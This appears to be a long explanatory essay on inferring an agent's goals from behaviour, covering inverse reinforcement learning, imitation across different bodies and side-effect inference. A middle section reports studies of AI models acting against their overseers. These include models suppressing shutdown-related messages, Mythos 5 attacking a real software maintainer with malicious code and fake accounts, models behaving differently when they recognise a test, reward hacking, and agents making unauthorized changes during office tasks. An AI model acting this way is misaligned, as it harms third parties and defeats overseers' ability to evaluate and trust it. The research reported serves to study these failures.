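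In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also put a smaller value on another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest route allows. Moving the walls can show that y matters. In a further maze, the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 means that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, as much as x.

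An observer who can make any action lead to any state needs few experiments. The procedure starts with a knockout tournament to find the state the agent likes best. In each pair of states, the agent can stay where it is or switch to the other state, and its choice shows which one it prefers. One experiment can include many pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the state the agent likes least.

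The observer then gives the worst state a value of 0 and the best a value of 1, and offers the agent gambles between them. Suppose a state's true value is 0.3. The agent can stay in that state or take a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of the best state and a 50 per cent chance of the worst. It takes the gamble, so the state's value is below 0.5. It then refuses a gamble with a 25 per cent chance of the best state and accepts one with a 37.5 per cent chance, so the value is between 0.25 and 0.375. Each experiment halves the range of possible values for every state at once. With 64 states, six experiments find the best, six find the worst, and seven more narrow every other value to a range of less than 0.01.

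The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every new environment and that its rewards depend only on the state and never change. The observer must know how each environment works and see what the agent would do in every state. These assumptions cause less trouble here than similar ones did in planning-based inference, because the agent only ever chooses between staying put and one simple alternative. Even a weak planner can work out which choice a given reward would favour, so the observer doesn't need to match the agent's planning ability. For example, a spectator who cannot follow Kasparov's games could offer him a choice between two finished positions and see which he prefers.

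The demonstrator may still know something the observer does not. Kasparov might choose a position for a reason the spectator cannot see, and an agent might refuse to stay in a state because it expects something to happen there that the observer does not expect. Skalse and Abate's result about wrong transition probabilities applies when an observer builds the environments but misjudges how they work.

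Amin and Singh consider unlimited control over an environment unrealistic. For an observer with a restricted choice, they propose choosing the environment that would rule out the most reward functions even if it produced its least informative result. This needs more experiments than the best possible strategy, but only by a logarithmic factor. They tested it in a simulated grid of 100 squares, where the observer could only build walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. On average, the best method confined to a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to predicting what the agent would want in new tasks. It notes that even when a person and a machine cooperate, the ambiguity persists if they only work on one task.

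### Why past behaviour only limits the possibilities

Experiments take time and may be dangerous, so an observer might prefer to predict how the demonstrator would respond to a change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how far an observer can do this from past behaviour. It considers an AI system that chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of the world. The observer can see the utility that each decision produces, but not the model.

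They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the setting where the observer has watched it. This is plausible for a system that learned by trial and error in that setting, but the assumption doesn't specify what the system believes about other settings.

In their main example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its goal is the patient's recovery. Blood pressure also affects recovery. The example has five equally common kinds of patient, two of which have good blood pressure. The observer knows how many of them recover:

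| | Recover, of the 2 with good blood pressure | Recover, of the 3 with poor blood pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Treatment 1 | 2 | 1 |

Now suppose that the patients also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. The drug changes nothing for the two whose blood pressure was already good. The records do not show how many of the other three would recover, so treatment 1 could cure between 2 and 5 of the five patients, and treatment 0 between 1 and 4.

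The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.4, and the smallest possible advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is 1/5 − 5/5 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's smallest possible advantage were above zero. Both are negative, so the observer can rule out neither. The records still raise both figures, which would be −1 with no information.

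Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit the records equally well. In one, treatment 1 would cure 80 per cent of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 would cure 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 would cure 40 per cent and treatment 0 would cure 80 per cent. Two systems with the same goal and identical records could therefore still choose different treatments once the second drug was introduced.

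Prediction is easier if the new condition was already common. Suppose nine patients in ten had good blood pressure from the start, and treatment 1 cured all nine while treatment 0 cured four of them. On the second drug, treatment 1 would cure at least nine in ten and treatment 0 at most five, so the observer could be sure the system would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues also proved that watching a system in several settings, where experiments have fixed some of the relevant variables, gives tighter bounds than watching it in one. But if the observer knows only which variables a change affects, and not how it affects them, past behaviour cannot rule out any choice.

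These bounds assume that the system pursues the recorded utility. An observer who is trying to infer the goal cannot assume this, and so gets weaker bounds. If the system has its own notion of recovery, which agrees with the records in at least 90 per cent of the cases where they show a recovery, the bounds fall from −0.4 to −0.64 and from −0.8 to −0.82. If there is no known connection between the two notions, both bounds fall to −1.

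A disturbance can also mislead the observer, as in the medical example. If the system switches to treatment 0 when the second drug arrives, an observer who thinks treatment 1 works better may conclude that the system does not care about recovery. But the system may care just as much and have a different belief about the drug. The person with the rectangle is less likely to cause this confusion, because they can see the effect of each adjustment and continue until the size looks right. An observer should therefore let the demonstrator see what a disturbance has done and adapt to it, and should record where the demonstrator ends up rather than its first response. A doctor choosing an irreversible operation cannot adapt in this way, at least with that patient.

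### Varying what a language model is told

Researchers can put a language model in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this with 23 models in 11 simulated tasks and collected 628,653 samples. Each task gave the model a chance for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that violate norms or go against what people intended. In one task, the model chose which messages a chief executive would see, and could suppress a message that recommended discontinuing the model.

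The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, were more interested in changes in the rate of such behaviour than in the rate itself. If a model interferes with its own shutdown, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may be so contrived that it would push the model into almost anything. Removing the threat while keeping everything else the same helps to distinguish these explanations.

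They varied 12 factors independently and fitted the equation

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)),

where b is a starting level for each model and task, and each c is the effect of one factor. A factor that doubles the odds raises the rate from about 1 to 2 per cent, or from 33 to 50.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently. In 92 per cent of the cases where a stated goal or a conflict made a significant difference, it increased unsanctioned behaviour. Threats to the model had less consistent effects.

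Of the factors the researchers varied, the one most like Marken's test was whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its apparent purpose. An agent that acts to get a result should lose interest in an action that cannot produce it, but this factor had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences and were responding to more prominent features of the story. They add that their hints about whether the action would work were often subtle, while conflicts and threats could take up several paragraphs. The finding is only weak evidence about motive, because a model that missed the hint would have behaved just like one that did not care about the result.

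They also compared six strategic factors, which should matter to an agent calculating how to get what it wants, with six others, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what all 12 explained together, and that share showed no clear trend as models became more capable. More capable models did tend to be more sensitive to conflicts of goals. The clearest example was a task in which a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no conflict. When there was one, the transcripts showed that they often stopped to ask the user for clarification. The outcome alone would not distinguish this caution from defiance, because the email goes unsent either way.

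The first versions of the tasks typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. This can create false evidence of a motive. If researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, almost any later change, including removing the threat, will reduce the misbehaviour. To limit this problem, the researchers tested their revisions on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. The comparisons between factors are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the effects may differ in situations that weren't designed to produce misbehaviour.

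AISI also used this approach to investigate an incident in its own testing. In July 2026, it had Anthropic's model Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

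In its reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. If the attack depended on that belief, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, such models work from a summary of their work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and inserted as many as 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They either let the model continue from there or asked it about the maintainer.

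With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

The attack therefore did not depend on the model believing that the maintainer was simulated, which would have excused it. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's reasoning was biased towards completing the assigned task, because its invalid arguments about the maintainer always favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. It often inferred this from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a human developer could just as well have written. They say their evidence for the role of training that rewards task completion is relatively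 indirect. The added clues were about the maintainer, not about whether the attack would help to retrieve the data, so they tested the excuse more directly than the proposed motive of completing the task.

In these runs, an explicit prohibition changed the model's behaviour far more than facts about who would suffer did. A model whose goal was to get the data by any means would have had as much reason to attack after the prohibition as before it.

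### Agents that recognize a test

A demonstrator may respond to being in an experiment rather than to the observer's change. With a language model, this can skew the result in either direction. A model that thinks its target is simulated may attack more readily because nobody would get hurt, while one that thinks researchers are checking its conduct may behave better than usual.

Both problems affected the work on Mythos 5. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs. In the same scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60 per cent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models considered much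 more often that the exercise might be a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models had better goals or were better at recognizing the test.

Behaving well and appearing to behave well look the same whenever the agent believes that someone is checking, just as the area and perimeter of the 4 by 4 rectangle are both 16. No number of tests that the agent recognizes will distinguish the two goals.

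An observer can treat the agent's suspicion that it is being tested as one more factor to vary. The propensity study varied the label that the model had to put on its reasoning. A label common in published alignment tests made a small difference to the most capable group of models, which suggests that they had learned to associate it with tests. Whether an action would work and whether people would review it also changed how often the Claude 4.5 models mentioned being tested, about as much as threats and conflicts did. So a change meant to test one motive can also alter how closely the model thinks someone is watching, and the observer may attribute the effect to the wrong cause.

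AISI's researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognized that it is being tested, because a model whose only goal was to pass would behave the same way.

A capability gap makes this problem worse, since a stronger demonstrator is more likely to recognize a test staged by a weaker observer. Unplanned disturbances can help. If a burst water main closes the usual road on one of the stranger's forty mornings and the car still reaches the airport, the stranger learns as much as from setting up a roadblock. The driver also has no reason to suspect a test. But the stranger has to wait for such an event and can't choose which possible goals it will help tell apart.

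## Reaching the same result by a different route

A learner often has to reach the demonstrator's result by a different route, because it cannot perform the demonstrator's actions or cannot make sense of them. A driver does the same when the usual road to the airport is closed. Engineers call the problem imitation from observation when the learner sees the demonstrator's states but not its actions.

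Suppose the demonstrator is a climber who goes straight over a wall to a flag on the other side. The climber's path has five squares: the start, the foot of the wall, the top, the far foot and the flag. The learner can walk but not climb, so to reach the flag it must go along the wall, round the end and back, over seven squares that the climber never touches. Whether a method penalises this detour depends on how much of the climber's path the learner must reproduce.

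### Recovering the actions

The method that keeps most of the path works out which actions the demonstrator took. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, have the learner act at random before it sees any demonstration, and record which actions took it from one state to the next. The learner uses these records to train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates

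P(a | s, s′),

the probability that action a caused the move from state s to state s′. When a demonstration arrives, the model labels each step with the most probable action, and the learner trains a policy to choose those actions in those states. It needs little or no practice after the demonstration, which is useful when practice is slow or dangerous.

This method fails at the step from the foot of the wall to the top. None of the walker's actions can produce that step, but the model can only choose among those actions. It might choose "walk forwards", which would send the walker into the wall. In one version of the method, the learner practises and retrains its model, but practice can't reveal an action its body lacks. The policy also can't guide the walker on the detour, because it was trained only on squares the climber visited. A learner that could rejoin the climber's path after a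 move or two could still use the rest of the demonstration, but here the far foot of the wall is eight moves away.

### Matching each step

A year later, the same researchers stopped trying to recover actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (GAIfO; Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) trains the learner to have the same effect on the world as the demonstrator. A classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the learner's by the states before and after each step. The learner earns reward for steps that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's.

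A learner with a ladder could do well under GAIfO, since it could get from the foot of the wall to the top by different actions. The walker cannot do well, because the climber never makes any of the steps on the detour, and the classifier can easily learn to recognize them as the learner's.

Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, avoid the contest between learner and classifier, which can make training unstable. They measure how far the learner's steps diverge from the demonstrator's by averaging

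log (learner's probability of the step / demonstrator's probability of the step)

over the steps the learner takes. If the demonstrator never takes a step, its probability is zero, so a single step of the detour would make the divergence infinite. In practice, a smooth estimate of the demonstrator's behaviour makes the penalty large but finite. Boborzi and colleagues also use the divergence to choose the best version of a learner when nobody can measure the true reward. In the wall example, that could mean rejecting a version that had reached the flag.

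### Matching the places visited

A looser requirement is that the learner spends its time in the same states as the demonstrator, in any order. *f-IRL* states the objective as

L(θ) = D(ρ_E ‖ ρ_θ).

Here ρ_E(s) is the share of time the demonstrator spends in state s, and ρ_θ(s) is the share spent there by an agent that pursues a reward function with parameters θ. D measures how much the two distributions differ. One option for D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also underlies the kind of training GAIfO uses. Measured in bits, it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

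The table gives this divergence from the climber for two things the walker could do. In the first two columns of figures, the recording stops when someone reaches the flag. In the last two, it lasts 100 time steps, and anyone who reaches the flag stays there.

| What the walker does | Steps, recording stops at the flag | Squares, recording stops at the flag | Steps, recording continues | Squares, recording continues |
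| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paces between the start and the foot of the wall | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Walks round to the flag | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The penalty for a detour can depend on when the recording ends. If it stops at the flag, a walker who succeeds scores worse than one who only paces the near side, because the seven extra squares count against the first walker, while the second stays where the climber went. If the recording continues, the time at the flag outweighs the difference in route, and the walker who succeeds scores far better.

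An observer can avoid this by choosing what to compare. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) points out that a learner can match selected features of the states instead of the full states, and that the target distribution need not be one that any policy could produce. If the observer compares only final squares, the walker who reaches the flag has a divergence of 0. But the observer then has to know that the final square is what matters.

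Matching states also discards the order in which they occur. A person running clockwise round a track visits the same places as a person running anticlockwise. Torabi and colleagues cite cyclic tasks as a reason for matching steps instead.

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied what happens when a learner tries to match the visited states of a demonstrator whose actions have different effects. They give a test for whether any policy could achieve the match, based on whether the flows into and out of every state can balance. The walker fails this test, because it can never arrive at the top of the wall. They also prove a limit on how much reward the learner loses, compared with learning from a demonstrator whose actions work like its own:

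loss ≤ γ × R × d / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor per step, and R is the largest possible reward in one step. The distance d is the largest difference between the effects of any action for the two agents. It ranges from 0 to 2, and reaches 2 if some action never has the same result for both.

Climbing takes the demonstrator to the top and leaves the walker at the foot, so d is 2. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula limits the loss to 180, although the learner could never lose more than 10. The limit is informative only when d is below 0.11, so no action can have a different result in more than about 5.6 per cent of cases. The theorem is therefore useful for two similar cars, but not for a climber and a walker.

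### Small differences in the world

Experiments show that even moderate differences in physics between demonstrator and learner can make imitation much worse. In *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Gangwani and Peng (2020) trained simulated bodies to run or hop by imitating a single demonstration of 1,000 states. The learner had the same type of body as the demonstrator, but with half the gravity, twice the body density, or three times the joint friction.

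"State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch" compares GAIfO with its own method, I2L. I2L scores each whole run by roughly how far the learner's states would have to move to coincide with the demonstrator's, so near misses get credit. It keeps the learner's five closest runs and trains the learner to imitate them. The learner knows which actions produced these runs, and its body can perform those actions.

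| Simulated body | GAIfO, same gravity | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, same gravity | I2L, half gravity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
| Walker | 3,122 | 2,995 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 1,683 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 594 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

The scores are true rewards, which the learners never saw. Halving gravity lowered GAIfO's score by 70 per cent on the Half-Cheetah and 83 per cent on the Ant, while I2L's fell by 21 and 51 per cent. When the Half-Cheetah's body was twice as dense, the score of a third method, which used a classifier of single states, fell from 5,974 to 923, while I2L's fell from 5,240 to 3,975. Methods that also received the demonstrator's actions generally did worse than I2L, because those actions had different effects in the learner's world.

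I2L copes better with changed gravity, but it would not solve the wall example. If the recording stops at the flag and distance is counted in rows and columns, the pacing walker's positions would have to move an average of 1.5 squares to match the climber's, and those of the walker who goes round would have to move at least 1.7. The pacing walker would therefore score better, even with credit for near misses.

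Another approach is to extract a reward from the demonstrator's states and let the learner maximise it, without having to match those states. The *f-IRL* experiments tested this by recovering a reward from a simulated four-legged ant running forward, then using it to train an ant with two legs shrunk and disabled, which needed a very different gait. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −29.9 on the disabled ant. A policy trained from scratch on the recovered reward scored 141.1, less than half the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward.

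With such a reward, the walker could probably accept seven poor squares to reach the flag. But *f-IRL* finds the reward by comparing the demonstrator with a simulated agent that pursues each candidate reward almost optimally. It is therefore still planning-based inference, even though it uses no action data. An observer with the wrong map could misread a strange route, as in the closed-road example.

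### Rewarding progress

Two agents can pass through different states and still be equally far along with a task. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens in a cup. A person might scoop up all five, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper might have to move them one at a time.

XIRL trains a network to turn each video frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding. During training, it takes a frame from one video, finds the nearest match in another video, and looks for that match's nearest counterpart back in the first. The network learns to make this round trip end at the frame where it began. Frames from the same stage of the task therefore get similar embeddings, even if the videos run at different speeds. The reward is

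r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where φ(s) is the embedding of the current image, g is the average embedding of the last frames of all the videos, and κ sets the scale. The reward is about −1 at the start of the task and close to 0 at the end.

Zakka and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional task in which an agent, either a gripper or a stick of one of three lengths, pushes three blocks into a zone. The longest stick could sweep up all the blocks at once and took 48 steps on average, while the gripper took 111. They trained each of the four bodies with a reward learned from videos of the other three. Their method, XIRL, worked significantly better than the other learned rewards. Videos of people also helped a simulated robot arm learn a pushing task with less practice than it needed with the task's own reward. They had not yet trained a physical robot.

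XIRL might still penalise the walker's detour for a while. Suppose it was trained only on videos of climbers, and gives a reward of −0.6 at the foot of the wall, −0.9 on each square of the detour, −0.2 at the far foot and 0 at the flag. Going round gives a total reward of 7 × (−0.9) − 0.2 = −6.5, and waiting at the foot gives −0.6 per step, so the detour is better than waiting if at least 11 steps remain. Videos of other agents walking round the wall could remove the penalty, because the network could learn that the detour is a stage on the way to the flag.

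### Keeping only success

The least demanding method rewards the learner only for finishing. A classifier is trained on images of the completed task as positive examples and other images as negative ones, and the learner's reward is the classifier's estimated probability of success. This is the engineering counterpart of emulation in children and apes. If the classifier has learned to recognize an agent at the flag, going round loses the walker only the reward it could have collected by arriving sooner. The reward also doesn't penalize damage along the way, such as trampled flower beds.

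However, the learner pursues the classifier's output rather than success itself. Suppose every positive example shows an agent with the flag filling the top left of the picture. The learner might find a spot on the near side of the wall from which the flag appears in the same part of the picture, and stay there. The robot that seemed to grasp an object by holding its manipulator in front of the camera fooled human judges in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this reward hacking, where an agent earns reward through a flaw in the reward function without doing what its designers wanted. It gives the example of a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality.

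A classifier may be accurate on recorded demonstrations and still fail here, because a learner in training produces images that no demonstration contains. Zakka and colleagues mention a remedy from Singh and others (2019), which is to add the learner's own states to the negative examples. If the learner stops at the misleading spot, the classifier learns that this spot is not a success. But real successes also become negative examples. If the learner always succeeds, and the classifier sees equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the classifier can do no better than give each success a probability of 50 per cent.

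Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested a success classifier on the same sweeping task. They learned rewards from three of the bodies and used those rewards to train the medium-length stick. Most of the methods learned from 600 demonstrations of mixed quality, ranging from runs that moved no blocks into the zone to runs that moved all three. Before training with each reward, they measured how often it ranked a pair of recorded runs correctly. They simulated the human feedback from the true reward.

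| Source of the reward | Pairs ranked correctly | Result of training on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XIRL, successful runs only | 84% | Moved all three blocks quickly and consistently |
| 5,000 comparisons between runs | 85% | Much better than XIRL on mixed runs, but tended to stop at two blocks |
| XIRL, with runs grouped by quality | 71% | Slightly worse than the comparisons |
| Success classifier | 76% | Poor |
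| XIRL, mixed runs | 75% | Could not get a single block close to the zone |

The success classifier ranked recorded runs better than the grouped version of XIRL did, but was much less useful for training. Mattson and colleagues note that a reward can rank most runs correctly and still be wrong about a small, critical set of states. The experiment does not show whether the learner exploited the classifier's mistakes or got too little guidance before it had finished anything. The cause is clearer for XIRL on mixed runs, where the problem was probably that the method lined up the ends of failed runs with the ends of successful ones, and its reward rose at the end of a failure as if the task were complete.

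This matters when the demonstrator's plan is opaque, because the observer may not be able to tell which demonstrations succeeded. In the experiment, XIRL needed that information to work. Grouping the runs took about 600 ratings, far fewer than the 5,000 comparisons, but someone still had to know what a good result looked like.

### Rewards from human video since 2025

More recent work often tracks the objects instead of the demonstrator's body. *X-Sim* (2025) describes a system that builds a realistic simulation from a video of a person and rewards a simulated robot for what happens to the objects. The system then uses the simulated robot's behaviour to train a policy that controls a real robot from camera images. It needs no recordings of a real robot's actions.

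*GenFlowRL* (2025) tests a similar reward on a physical robot arm, using five demonstrations by a human hand for each of four tasks: picking and placing, pouring, pivoting and folding. The reward rose steadily as the arm performed motions corresponding to the person's. But these motions were preset, so the test shows that the reward tracks progress on a real robot but doesn't show that a robot can learn the task from it.

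Tracking objects removes the difference between a hand and a gripper, but the reward can still penalise a different route. If the climber carries a parcel over the wall, a reward that compares the parcel's motion with the demonstration will penalise a walker who carries it round, while a reward based on the parcel's final position will not.

Learning a reward is now one of several ways to use human video. *EasyMimic* (2026) divides methods into those that edit videos to make people look more like robots, those that extract high-level information such as rewards or sub-tasks, and those that align human and robot movements directly. *Trajectory Conditioned Cross-embodiment Skill Transfer* (2025) criticizes earlier approaches for relying on reinforcement learning, needing matched pairs of human and robot recordings, or failing when the bodies differ in shape. Its method uses the motion of selected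 points in a human video to generate a video of a robot doing the task.

*BATCH* (2026) extends the idea behind XIRL. It matches stages of human and robot videos despite their different speeds, and uses the matches to train a policy directly. *RoboReward* (2026) continues work on success detection with general-purpose vision-language reward models for robots.

Copying movements has limits, even with plenty of video. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) considers a system that turns images of a person and of a robot into the same description of the object, then uses one shared rule to choose the action. Because the description is the same, the rule would have to give both bodies the same movement. The paper concludes that this is "guaranteed to fail" on its videos of natural, unconstrained human movement, and gives each body its own components.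 The same problem arises at the foot of the wall, where the climber's correct move is wrong for the walker.

### A different body and a weaker planner

Having a different body from the demonstrator is only partly like being a worse planner. In both cases the learner cannot rely on repeating what it saw, and has to use its own abilities to reach the result. But a weak chess player can physically make every move Kasparov makes. Behavioural cloning from observation could easily recover those moves, since two successive positions show which piece moved. The learner could then repeat a move in a position it had seen, but would not know what to do in a new one.

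The learners in these experiments could also find a solution once they had a good reward. In the sweeping task, all four bodies learned to move the blocks when trained on the true reward, so the main obstacle was getting a reward from someone else's videos. By contrast, a weak chess player who correctly infers that Kasparov is trying to give checkmate still cannot beat a grandmaster. Long practice can partly make up for weak planning, and Gangwani and Peng gave their learners 5 million time steps in simulation. A learner with only one attempt, or without an accurate simulator, cannot practice that way.

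The researchers also understood the tasks. They knew that the blocks belonged in the zone, and chose images in which anyone could see whether the blocks were there. An observer who knows much less than the demonstrator may not know what to photograph.

A more direct experiment would give both agents the same body but let the demonstrator plan 20 moves ahead and the learner only two. Mattson and colleagues varied the demonstrators' skill by adding random actions, which made them worse. Their results show how much harm bad demonstrations can do, but not whether a learner can use the outcomes a demonstrator achieves through good moves that the learner cannot understand.

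## Side effects that the end state hides or reveals

The walker who goes round the wall to the flag may trample a flower bed that the climber never went near. To avoid such damage, the walker needs to know what the climber cared about besides reaching the flag. The end state gives some evidence of this, both in what the demonstrator changed and in what it left alone.

### Three readings of a by-product

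Suppose the river beside the factory ends up two degrees warmer every time the chemist makes a batch of the drug. The chemist may want the warm water, perhaps for a fish farm downstream. Or the chemist may dislike it but tolerate it because cooling the water would cost too much, or may never have noticed it. All three explanations predict a warmer river after every batch, so observing twenty more batches would not change the odds between them.

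The apprentice makes the drug by another route, so how the apprentice should treat the river depends on the chemist's attitude to the warm water. If the chemist wants it, the apprentice should heat the river too. If the chemist only tolerates it, the apprentice should keep the river cool whenever that is easy. If the chemist never noticed it, the apprentice should ask. A log ratio of the chemist's results to a measured baseline would always suggest that the chemist wants the warm water, because the river is warm when the works is running and cold when it is shut.

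A change in the situation can distinguish between these interpretations. Suppose someone installs a cooler that costs nothing to run. A chemist who merely tolerated the warm water would switch it on, and one who wanted the warm water would leave it off. One who hadn't noticed that the water was warm would probably also leave it off until they found out. If running the cooler instead reduces the yield by 1 per cent, and a chemist who knows about the warm water leaves the cooler off, then avoiding the warm water is worth at most 1 per cent of the yield to that chemist.

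Some side effects leave no trace in the end state. If the river cools before the apprentice measures it, the apprentice will not know it was ever warm. A driver who holds up an ambulance for two minutes arrives at the same airport as one who gives way. Other side effects last, but in features the observer does not record.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often a check on the goal misses changes of this second kind. It tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task had a list of conditions for success and a separate list of the changes the user had authorized. In one task, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the company also has an internal ticket about the outage. A model that sends the reply and also comments on the ticket meets the conditions for success but does more than the user authorized.

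The models met the conditions in 89.2 per cent of runs, and 12.8 per cent of those successful runs included an unauthorized change. That second figure is too high as a measure of hidden side effects, because it includes 45 ambiguous tasks where the right response was to ask a question and any end state counted as a success. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

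DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same success rate (87.6 and 88.1 per cent), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent. An observer who saw only whether the tasks were done would have rated them as equals. The benchmark counts breaches of permission whether or not they cause harm, so some of these changes may have been welcome. But in about half of the runs with an unauthorized change, the change was visible outside the organization, for example as an email to a customer.

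### Evidence from things left intact

What the demonstrator did not change can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a place that people can reach by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have evidently been avoiding it, and a newly arrived robot can infer that it should do the same.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). In their main example, a robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been moving about. Alice tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase on the way. The robot sees only the current state of the room, s₀. As in the chemist example, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, here including the number of broken vases. It estimates the weights, θ,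 as follows:

1. Start with a guess at θ.
2. Work out how Alice would act with those weights, assuming she is Boltzmann-rational.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the pasts of T steps that could have led to the current state: p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ).
4. Change θ slightly in the direction that makes s₀ more probable, and go back to step 2.

The direction in step 4 is the gradient

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln p(past | θ).

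The first factor is how likely a particular past is, given the state of the room and the current guess about the weights. The second factor is the change in the weights that would make that past more probable. In a world without chance events, the second factor equals the features that occur in that past minus the features Alice would be expected to produce from the same starting point. If the current guess is that Alice doesn't care about vases, the simulated Alice sometimes breaks the vase, but no past that leads to the observed room contains a broken vase. This difference pushes the weight on broken vases below zero.

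A simplified version shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose Alice has two equally short routes across the room, one of which goes through the vase. If she does not care about vases, the vase survives one crossing with probability 1/2 and ten crossings with probability 1/1,024. If she does care, it almost certainly survives all ten. An intact vase after ten crossings favours the hypothesis that she cares by about 1,024 to 1.

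If the vase stands in a corner that none of Alice's sensible routes cross, it survives whether or not she cares about it, so finding it intact is no evidence either way. Shah and colleagues also built this case, and RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero. The robot's own route led through the corner, and it broke the vase.

A learner also can't infer from the intact flower bed by the wall whether the climber cared about the flowers, because the climber went straight over the wall and would have left them unharmed either way. This problem especially affects a learner that takes a different route, because it passes things that the demonstrator never had a chance to damage.

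### How the methods did in five small worlds

Shah and colleagues compared four methods in grid worlds. The first robot only followed its instructions. The second was also penalized for any difference from the world's initial state. The third used relative reachability, a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. The fourth added the reward inferred by RLSP to its instructions.

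| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for any difference | Relative reachability | RLSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase in the way | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Toy train | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Apples | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Batteries, robot told to keep the train running | Passed | Passed if the penalty was small | Passed if the penalty was small | Passed |
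| Batteries, robot not told | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Far-away vase | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any difference from the starting state broke the train at once, because this stopped its position from changing. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, since it did not help explain the state of the room.

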